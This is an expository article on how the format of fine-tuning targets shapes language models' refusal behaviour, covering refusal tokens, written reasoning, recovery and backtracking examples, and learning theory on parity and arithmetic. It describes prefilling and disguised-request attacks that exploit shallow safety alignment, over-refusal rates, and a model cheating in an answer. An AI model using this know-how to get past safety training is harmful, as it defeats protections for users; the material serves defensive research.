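# How the Format of Training Targets Shapes What Language Models Learn About Safe Behaviour

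## Training targets and what it means to change their format

Given some text, a large language model computes the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

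Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Two kinds of further training turn a base model into an assistant.

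In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights until it imitates those responses token by token. The response in each pair is the training target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often use the two methods in sequence. The open Tülu 3 recipe that Lambert describes uses about a million supervised examples, then about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally a short stretch of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

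Reinforcement learning has no target text fixed in advance, so format affects training through the earlier supervised examples and the reward. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour. They gave a reward of up to 1.0 for a correct prediction and added 0.5 if the response had the expected format, so a response could earn a third of the maximum reward for its format alone.

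### The loss, and how it splits

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a prompt x and a target made of tokens y₁ to y_T, supervised fine-tuning uses

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Suppose the target "I can't help" is three tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

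*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes each term of the same quantity as a measure of how far the model's prediction lies from a distribution that puts all its probability on the one token the example contains. All other tokens are equally wrong under that distribution, so where the target has "can't", "cannot" is as wrong as "gladly". This is one reason why the wording of a target can matter even when its meaning stays the same.

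Developers mask the prompt, so its tokens add no terms to the loss. The model still reads these tokens, and they affect every later prediction, but training does not push the model to produce them. Unmasked tokens also affect later predictions, but they are in the loss, so the model learns to produce them too.

Now let the target consist of some reasoning z followed by an answer y. By the ordinary rules of probability,

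log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

The first term trains the model to write the reasoning, and the second trains it to give the answer after that reasoning. No term raises the probability of the answer given the request alone. How often the model refuses in use therefore depends on both its reasoning and how it answers after reasoning. If it reasons soundly 80% of the time, and refuses with probability 0.95 after sound reasoning and 0.3 after any other kind, it will refuse 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% of the time. A developer could raise that figure by working on either part.

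The split holds wherever the text is divided, including after the second token. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used it to separate a response's opening from its continuation. They forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin its responses with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", without changing its weights. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%; a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Much of the skill was already present in the base model's continuations, but the model seldom wrote the opening that led to them. Refusal openings, stock first words such as "I cannot", similarly influence the text that follows.

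### One refusal in six formats

Suppose a user asks a model, "My daughter is 19 and won't say where she goes at night. How can I follow her phone without her noticing?" The request is borderline, and the developer has decided that the model should decline. The table shows this decision in six formats.

| Format | Text after the request | Tokens in the loss | Tokens that only condition |
|---|---|---|---|
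| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | The sentence | The request |
| Labelled refusal | A special refusal label, then "I can't help with that." | The label and the sentence | The request |
| Reasoning then refusal | "She is 19, so an adult. Following her in secret takes away her say in the matter. I should decline." Then "I can't help with that." | The reasoning and the sentence | The request |
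| Refusal with reasons | "I can't help with that. She is 19, so an adult. Following her in secret takes away her say in the matter." | The refusal and the reasons | The request |
| Draft then critique | Draft: "Install a location app while she is out of the room." Critique: "This would help someone track an adult in secret." Final: "I can't help with that." | The critique and the final sentence; the draft too, if the model is to write drafts itself | The request, and the draft if the developer masks it |
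| Answer then confession | "I can't help with that." Then, on request, a report: "Asked for: a way to follow the phone. Not provided; I declined. Unsure: whether she had agreed to it." | The report; the answer has a training signal of its own | For the report: the request, the answer and the call for a report |

The label in the second row comes from *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which puts one special token before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary reply. Because the label is part of the response, the model has to predict it, and a developer can read its probability before the model writes the first word of the reply. When a control token is in the prompt instead, the developer supplies it and the model only conditions on it.

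The third and fourth rows contain nearly the same sentences in a different order. When the reasoning comes first, the model learns to refuse given the request and the reasoning, whereas when it comes after the refusal, the model learns to refuse given only the request and then to give reasons for having refused. In the second case, the reasons can affect *when* the model refuses only through changes to the shared weights, because the decision comes before them.

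Some text shapes a training target but is absent from the final training example. Deliberative alignment, for instance, trains a model to reason over written safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a stronger model is given the rules while it writes the reasoning and the response, and how the developers then discard the rules. During training, the rules are in neither the context nor the loss.

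The loss mask matters most when the training text includes drafts, because a model learns to write bad drafts if they are included in the loss. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) avoids this by keeping bad responses in the context and training only on the verdict that follows, so the model learns to judge bad responses without learning to write them. The sample response in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) instead begins with the model's own summary of the answer it plans to give, then checks whether that plan is safe. A model must learn to write the summary to be able to do this in use.

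Confession, finally, comes from reinforcement learning. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a second output after its answer and reward that output only for honesty. A model that cheated in its answer keeps whatever reward the answer received and can still be rewarded for admitting it cheated. In the confession, the model first lists what a good answer should have done and judges its answer on each item, then lists its doubts and judgement calls.

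### The example, the loss and the architecture

All six rows change the training example. A developer can instead change the loss, by masking some tokens, weighting some more heavily, or penalising large shifts in the model's probabilities at certain positions. A third option is to change the architecture, the network that turns text into probabilities, for instance by adding an output that gives a score instead of a next token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tried changing the examples and changing the loss to address the same weakness. They added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and turn to a refusal. Separately, they wrote a fine-tuning objective that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to what they were before fine-tuning.

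Changing the format of a training target usually changes the loss mask too, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, compared targets containing reasoning and an answer with targets containing only the answer, and deliberately used the same masking code for both. Even so, a longer target changes the balance of the loss. Their reasoning texts average about 54 words. If the answer adds two words and each word is one token, the answer supplies 2 of the 56 terms in the loss, whereas in the short target it supplies all of them. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, address this imbalance with a second round of training in which the model sees the reasoning as context and only the answer counts towards the loss.

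### Format and content

The format of a training example is its parts, order and surface form, and its content is the decision and facts it conveys. An automatic rule could turn every bare refusal in a dataset into a labelled one without any knowledge of the subject, but it could not add reasons, because someone has to supply them. In the example of the daughter and the phone, someone has to supply the point that the daughter is an adult and has a say. A model trained on that target has been given an argument that the bare refusal does not contain, so if it then behaves better, the cause may be the explanatory form or just the argument.

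The study by Ali and Hossain changes the content of the training targets along with their format. Both conditions use the same 1,030 training problems in Bangla, but GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning, so the longer targets also carry a stronger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems. On test problems from the same source, training on reasoning brought no significant gain for three of four models. On an outside benchmark, it beat answer-only training by 20 to 28 points for all four. Human raters found no significant improvement over the untrained models in the content of the reasoning, but the trained models were better at keeping to Bangla.

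The amount of training text is a further confound. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) compares training sets matched at 1,706 examples and 107 weight updates, but for one model the number of tokens in the loss ranges from 208,684 to 326,472 across the sets. Removing content does not give a cleaner comparison than adding it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) masks the numbers in worked solutions and keeps the wording, but acknowledges that the wording still carries information about how to approach the task.

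A few experiments come close to changing format alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token training mixture, adding no mathematics, and retrained the model from the same checkpoint with the same data order. When they forced responses to open with "Chicken", accuracy on the mathematics problems was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data, about what "Okay" achieved on the edited data. *OraclePhys* (2026) describes the opposite test, using questions about how structures move under load. A placebo set kept the exact format of the real training data but shuffled the answers. The model trained on it stayed near its starting level and got worse at questions about altered structures.

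These results are consistent. "Chicken" worked because it preceded thousands of real solutions, so the word could prompt the model to use what it had learned from them. With the shuffled answers, the format had nothing to elicit. Two experiments on mathematics and mechanics cannot settle how format affects refusals, but they make it reasonable to expect that format mostly determines when a model uses what it has learned from content.

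### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised ones, that a model complies with. If a model gives harmful answers to 66 of 330 such requests, the rate is 20%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same kind of request, the same definition of success, the same number of tries, and a judge that applies the definition accurately. If every request has a 20% chance of working on each try, ten independent tries raise the same model's rate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

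Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts, includes questions such as how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. A model that refuses 22 of 200 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 11%.

A model's over-refusal rate can't be inferred from its attack success rate, or the reverse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones, and Airavata-7B did badly on both measures (40.70% and 11.70%). A format that lowers attack success may have taught the model only to refuse more of everything, so the result is hard to interpret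 without the over-refusal rate. Even together, the two rates can miss partial compliance if each response is counted only as a yes or a no. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology prompts, nine of 18 frontier models partly complied with requests that could serve good or bad ends.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P's probability times the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. If a trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 at the first position of a reply, while the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence of the base model from the trained model is about 0.51, so the order of the distributions matters.

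In reinforcement learning, developers subtract a multiple of the measure from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Researchers also use it to find where in a response training has changed a model. Wang and colleagues compared a base model with its reinforcement-learned version token by token, giving both the same preceding text, and found that the divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small after that.

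## What written steps before an answer let a model learn

Some tasks are almost impossible for a model to learn from prompts and answers alone, but easy to learn when the target includes the intermediate steps. The standard example in learning theory is parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number.

Suppose each prompt is a string of eight bits, and the answer is the parity of four of them. The four positions, say 1, 2, 4 and 7, are the same in every example, but the model has to discover them. In the string 10110010, these positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1.

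An answer-only target for this prompt is "1". A learner that guessed positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 would have three of the four right, but its answers would be correct only when bits 7 and 8 matched, which is half the time. Random guessing is just as accurate, so the loss doesn't reflect how close the learner is. The learner has to find all four positions at once, out of 70 possible sets.

Now suppose the target gives the running parity after each hidden position, "1 1 0 1", while the prompt and final answer stay the same. The first number always equals bit 1, and every other bit matches it only half the time, so a few examples are enough to identify position 1. The second number depends on the first and on one more bit, for which seven candidates remain. In all, there are 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 candidates to check. With 32 hidden positions in a 64-bit string, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets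 of positions, but finding them one at a time leaves only 1,552 candidates to check.

### What the theorems prove

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved a gap of this kind for a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary. Half the bits counted towards the answer, and the written steps were the parities of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. The number of weight updates needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string if the target includes these steps, but without them the error stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

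The proof assumes that each step depends on only a few earlier results, and that during training the network is given the correct earlier steps instead of its own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning does the same if the steps in its data are correct. After training, the model has to build on its own earlier steps. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is then at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so with seven steps that each fail 1% of the time, it is at most 7%.

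They extended the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, as long as the target includes enough steps. They also tested the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, using models the size of BERT, which was released in 2018. On 32-bit strings, a transformer trained only on answers had learned nothing after more than two million updates, while one trained with steps learned the task easily.

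Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it is given correct intermediate results during training. However, they had fixed in advance the part of the network that computes the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which positions to combine.

Their experiments with 64-bit strings separate the effect of having room for intermediate steps from the effect of being trained on them. One version passed its output back through the network 31 times before answering, but only the final answer counted in the loss, and learning stalled almost immediately. A second version had a loss on every intermediate result but built on its own earlier outputs. Its intermediate results improved, but errors accumulated and its final answer never improved. A third version, which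 was given the correct earlier results, solved the task, as did one that filtered out uninformative steps.

In parity, the steps mainly reduce the searching needed to find the hidden set. Ten random eight-bit strings with their answers would rule out all 69 wrong sets more than nine times in ten, and the method schools teach for simultaneous equations would find the right set quickly even for long strings. Training by gradient, which nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, can't use this information because the average loss hardly changes from one hidden set to another. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result does not cover training on small random batches, which can learn parity from specially chosen starting weights.

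Written steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, however much computation it has. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a fixed rule that produces tokens one at a time, the last of which is the answer. If the training examples contain only that last token, the number needed can grow in proportion to the length of the chain, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the family of rules. If they contain the whole chain, the number needed does not grow with its length. A chain of 100 tokens amounts to 100 small examples of the same rule, each pairing the text so far with the next token. The theorem requires that the rule for the next token be learnable and that each prompt have one correct answer.

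Worked examples are more useful the more often their steps expose a wrong rule. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) quantify this in *CoT Information*. To reduce its error to ε, a learner that sees only answers needs about d/ε examples, where d measures the size of the family of rules, while a learner that also sees the steps needs about d/I(ε). I(ε) is −log p, where p is the probability that a wrong rule gives the same steps and answer as the correct rule on a random input. The wrong rule used is the one with the highest such probability among all rules whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

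Suppose the hardest rule to exclude gives wrong answers on just over 1% of inputs, but wrong steps or answers on 50%. Answers alone expose it in about one example in 100, while examples that include the steps expose it about half the time. I is then −log 0.5, or 0.69, which is 69 times the ε of 0.01. In simulations with small automata, machines that read symbols and move between a few states, Altabaa and colleagues predicted that training on steps would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and measured a reduction of between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a simple rule that generated 16 bits one at a time, the reduction was only about fivefold.

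In their theory, written steps can also do harm. If the model can reproduce the answers in the data but not the steps, training it to match both can leave no guarantee that its answers will be right. Answer-only examples would then be better.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Addition shows that order matters even when the written steps add no new facts. Working from right to left in 357 + 486 = 843, the units give 7 + 6 = 13, which is 3 carry 1; the tens give 5 + 8 + 1 = 14, which is 4 carry 1; and the hundreds give 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. A model that writes only "843" has to produce the 8 first, with none of this working in its context. To get the 8 right, it must account for the carry from the tens, which can depend on the units. In 357 + 446, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer is 803 instead of 793 only because the units carry.

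If the target is "348", the same digits in reverse, each digit depends only on its own column and a single carry. The model can recover that carry from the previous column. For example, if adding 7 and 6 produced the digit 3, the sum was 13 and the carry is 1.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. With ordinary targets, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed targets, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. In one comparison, the final scores were 87.18% with ordinary targets and 99.97% with reversed ones. Some of the gap may come from the dollar sign placed at each end of only the reversed examples. Lee and colleagues found that padding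 the numbers with zeros helped both formats and that the dollar sign could replace the padding.

Writing out the digit sums and carries further reduced the number of examples the model needed. It reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples when the working was short and with 1,000 when it was detailed, though each example was longer. The choice of steps also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared two detailed formats for subtraction. One worked through the columns and corrected a negative result at the end, and the other first decided which number was larger. The model did considerably worse with the second format, mostly because it got that comparison wrong.

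*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring reversed digits: the standard method computes them in that order. But in *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), a model of the same size trained on a million sums of four numbers converged faster with the ordinary format. In both formats, the model learned the highest digit first and the units last. Larger models, a pretrained model with a billion parameters and two kinds of written working did not produce the order that people use.

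Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the easiest correlations first. The inputs' leading digits alone give some information about the sum's leading digit, whereas a lower digit of one input doesn't help predict the sum's second digit unless the carry is known. A format that suits the textbook method therefore helps only if training leads the model towards something like that method. Lee and colleagues also found that reversed targets can lower accuracy in a model already trained on a lot of ordinary arithmetic.

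The same reasoning applies to an explanation placed after an answer. If the parity target were "1, because 1 1 0 1", the model would have to write the answer before it had any running result to read. Training on the explanation could then help only indirectly, by changing the weights that also produce the answer.

Such indirect effects can be large. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a model write the digits of a sum in reverse, so that the thousands digit came last, and removed that digit from the loss. The model never learned the three earlier digits, and their error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. Later text in a target can therefore affect what a model learns about earlier text, though this result concerns the digits of a single sum, not an explanation in words.

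### Does the structure of the steps matter more than their content?

Unlike the models above, which were trained from scratch, the model in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) was already good at mathematics. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned this open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought in which it checks its work and abandons failed approaches. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. It also rose to 90.8% on MATH-500 (up 6.0 points), 85.0% on AMC 2023 (up 17.5), 60.3% on OlympiadBench (up 12.7) and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (up 8.1). Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well.

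To find out which features of the examples mattered, Li and colleagues made several damaged versions of a different set, which contained 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They trained a fresh copy of the Qwen model on each version. For the wrong-answer condition, they instead used a similar number of solutions with wrong answers.

| Training examples | Average on four mathematics tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
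|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" targeted for removal | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 33.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 26.7 |
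| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 26.7 |
| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| 33% of steps replaced from other solutions | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| 67% of steps replaced from other solutions | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| 100% of steps replaced from other solutions | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the way each step follows from the ones before it matters, while the content of individual steps hardly does. Learning to use stock words like "Alternatively" or "Wait" is not enough. The model trained on fully shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained with 67% of steps deleted used these words 45 times as often as the starting model but was no more accurate.

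The table supports a narrower claim than "structure, not content", because the model could solve almost nothing when every digit was random. The loss plausibly explains the sudden collapse between 70% and 100%. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07, so the correct digit remains the best prediction. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write noise. Training can thus average out many errors if they are random, but we can infer little from this about systematic errors.

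The kinds of damage are also hard to compare. Shuffling changes only the order of the steps, so it is the cleanest test of structure. Deleting steps removes content, and replacing them adds irrelevant content. With a third of the steps affected, all three kinds of structural damage left the average between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as training on wrong answers, and a difference appeared only with heavier damage. Single scores are also noisy. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, which is the whole gap between training on correct solutions and training on solutions with half their digits randomized.

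The starting model's ability probably explains much of its tolerance for bad content. It could already do the arithmetic, and it learned from the examples when to check a result or try another approach. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when a perfect judge picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom succeeded even with eight attempts, gained little. This fits the experiments with "Okay" and "Chicken", where a format brought out skills that the model had learned elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues trained a model from scratch on examples with random values in the working, it needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy because the final answers were still correct.

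Written steps do not always help a capable model either. Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on short textbook-style solutions, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas the long solutions raised it to 89.2%. The short solutions came from a different source, so length may not be the only cause.

*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses "structure" in another sense. It divides a solution into a template, which is the wording that stays the same across problems of one type, and content, such as the numbers in a particular problem. If the template does not depend on the content, a model can learn it once and reuse it, and the number of patterns it must learn grows roughly linearly with the number of task types and the length of the text, rather than exponentially. With Li and colleagues' shuffled examples, the model copied the stock wording but still failed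 to connect the steps, which shows that such wording is not enough. Yang and colleagues restrict their theory to complex reasoning and say that it does not obviously apply to translation or chat.

### From checkable answers to judgements about safety

A decision to refuse can also depend on several facts in combination. In the example of the daughter's phone, it matters that she is an adult, that the tracking would be secret and that the answer would make it possible. If the target writes these facts down first, the model can use them when it decides. Training on written safety reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, relies on this. The subtraction experiment suggests that written steps don't make the hard judgement easier if the first one is "this request is harmful", because the model must then make that judgement in a single step, before it writes the others.

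Written steps will probably help less with safety decisions than with parity, where knowing three of the four positions gives no information about the answer. Harmful requests usually contain words or aims that predict the right decision by themselves, so a model can learn a lot from bare refusals. Written steps should help most with borderline requests, where the obvious cues conflict or suggest the wrong decision.

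Mathematical work can also be checked. Li and colleagues could discard solutions that reached the wrong result, and Wies and colleagues could compute every intermediate step. A developer who writes reasons for declining to help track the daughter has no such check, and two careful people might give different reasons or reach different decisions. Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee does not cover cases with several correct outputs, which they leave as an open problem.

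Tolerance for wrong content may not extend to safety reasoning either. A one-digit error in the reasoning about the phone can turn a 19-year-old daughter into a 9-year-old, and keeping track of a 9-year-old's whereabouts is ordinary parenting. Mistakes in safety reasoning are also less likely to be random. If the model that writes the examples routinely overstates danger, its mistakes all push towards refusal, and more examples will reinforce them.

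The parity network could not reach the answer without writing out its intermediate results. But a language model can often judge a request directly, so the reasons it writes may have little influence on its decision.

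## The first words of a response: refusals, recovery examples and refusal tokens

A bare refusal commits the response to refusing within two or three words, because text that starts with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Training can therefore lower the loss by making a stock opening more likely after harmful requests, without changing most of the model's other predictions. Qi and colleagues named this outcome "shallow safety alignment" in 2024. Their numbers come from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's first Gemma models, which are now well out of date.

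On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then gave openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue. Without an opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 14.4% after "I apologize", 8.1% after "I am unable" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The least effective opening reduced the rate to 16.4%. As with "Okay" in mathematics, the base model could already produce the desired kind of response when given the opening, but it seldom produced that opening itself.

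Qi and colleagues also gave the chat and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The KL divergence between the predictions was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how the chat model began a response, with little effect on how it continued a harmful one.

Ordinary training data does little to correct this. People who write demonstrations don't begin a response with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful text that the reward would penalise. Llama 3, released in 2024, showed the same pattern. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusal words in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 800 harmful requests, most of them disguised. These words appeared within the first five tokens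 478 times and later only twice.

### Why learning concentrates on the first tokens

For each token in the target, the loss pushes up the model's score for that token by 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request, and gives "that" a probability of 0.95 after "I can't help with". The push on "I" is 0.98, about twenty times the push of 0.05 on "that".

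Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this into a theorem. If the base model gives each next token a probability close to 1 after some point in the response, the training signal from there on is close to zero. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. But they treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, far below what the theorem assumes. The theorem therefore explains why the model learns more from early tokens, but not why it would learn nothing from later ones. Some of the training signal from later tokens will also cancel out, because one refusal continues with "help" where another has "assist".

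*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

These arguments apply however a refusal is worded. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a study of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, Labunets (2026) reports that uniform wording narrows the change further. Each token has its own vector inside the model, and training on a first token moves the model's internal state towards that token's vector. If every refusal starts with the same token, all the examples push in nearly the same direction. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses. For the first-token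 targets, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if four first tokens are equally common.

In controlled fine-tuning, greater variety in how refusals opened was associated with a higher stable rank, and the refusals were harder to remove by deleting a single direction from the model's internal state. The varied openings all express the same decision, so this is close to an effect of format alone, but the evidence comes from one small model.

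Safety classifiers, which judge whether a response is harmful, may learn a related shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined a classifier training set in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". A classifier could do well on these examples by recognising refusal phrases and ignoring the text that follows them.

### Recovery examples

Write h for a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ for its first token. Then

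p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose that before safety training, a harmful answer's first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, that falls to 0.0008, and the model would almost never give the answer in an ordinary safety test. But if a response does begin with that token, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.8. This could happen because of a disguised request, an unlucky random draw or a system that lets users write the start of the response. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of a harmful answer's opening.

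If training cut the probability of continuing after a bad start to 0.01 but left the probability of a bad start at 0.5, the model would give the answer with probability 0.005. It would look worse on an ordinary test, but it would nearly always stop after a bad start.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey published in April 2024, suggested training on conversations that begin with compliance and then turn to refusal. Qi and colleagues tried this soon afterwards. They build each recovery example from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They choose a cut-off k, place the first k tokens of h after the request, and train the model to write r from there. The harmful tokens add nothing to the loss.

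For the request about the daughter's phone, a recovery example might read "Install a location app while she I can't help with that." The harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence. Ordinary data doesn't contain examples like this because no human demonstrator would write them.

Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues used 256 triplets and mixed them with harmless instructions, for which the original Llama-2-7B-Chat had written the answers. These kept the model close to its old behaviour on everyday requests. With y′ as the answer to a harmless instruction x′, the average loss was

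L = 0.2 × [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

In the mildest test, which supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The protection carried over less well to prompts that a program had optimised to draw out compliance, which still succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

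That comparison is with a model that had no extra training, so some of the gain could come from seeing 256 more refusals. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* offers a closer comparison because it trains the base version of Llama-3-70B on safety data in several formats. On one test, the attack success rate was 95.0% with ordinary refusals, 25.0% with recovery examples, and 4.0% with a third format. The third format uses recovery examples and adds a loss term that rewards "sorry" as the next token at every position of the harmful answer, so a 100-token answer trains the model to start refusing at 100 positions instead of one.

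On a test that disguised requests as programming tasks, only the third format got below 73%. Recovery examples make it easier for a model to abandon a harmful answer, but the model must still recognise that the answer is harmful.

### Targets that take back part of an answer

A recovery example leaves the harmful fragment on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset token after an unsafe beginning, followed by a new, safe response. Software then deletes everything before the token.

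Supervised fine-tuning on such examples achieved little. Llama-3-8B trained this way used the reset token in only 0.2% of its responses and gave unsafe responses to 4.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.3% for a model trained without the token. Zhang and colleagues then added preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse. The unsafe rate dropped to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without the reset token. The model now reset in 49.9% of its responses to these prompts, sometimes after a safe beginning. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word.

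Deleting a whole response is wasteful if only one sentence is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains the model to mark the unsafe passage, repeat it and write a replacement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) shortened the marking and repetition to two tokens, one naming the type of violation and one giving the number of tokens to delete. They build each example by inserting an unsafe passage into a good answer, then train the model to delete the passage and continue with the original text.

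They tested this on responses with harmful text placed in the middle. Five ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families had attack success rates of 68% to 81%. After supervised fine-tuning on the new format, the rates were 3% to 6%, and reinforcement learning did not clearly lower them further (3% to 7%).

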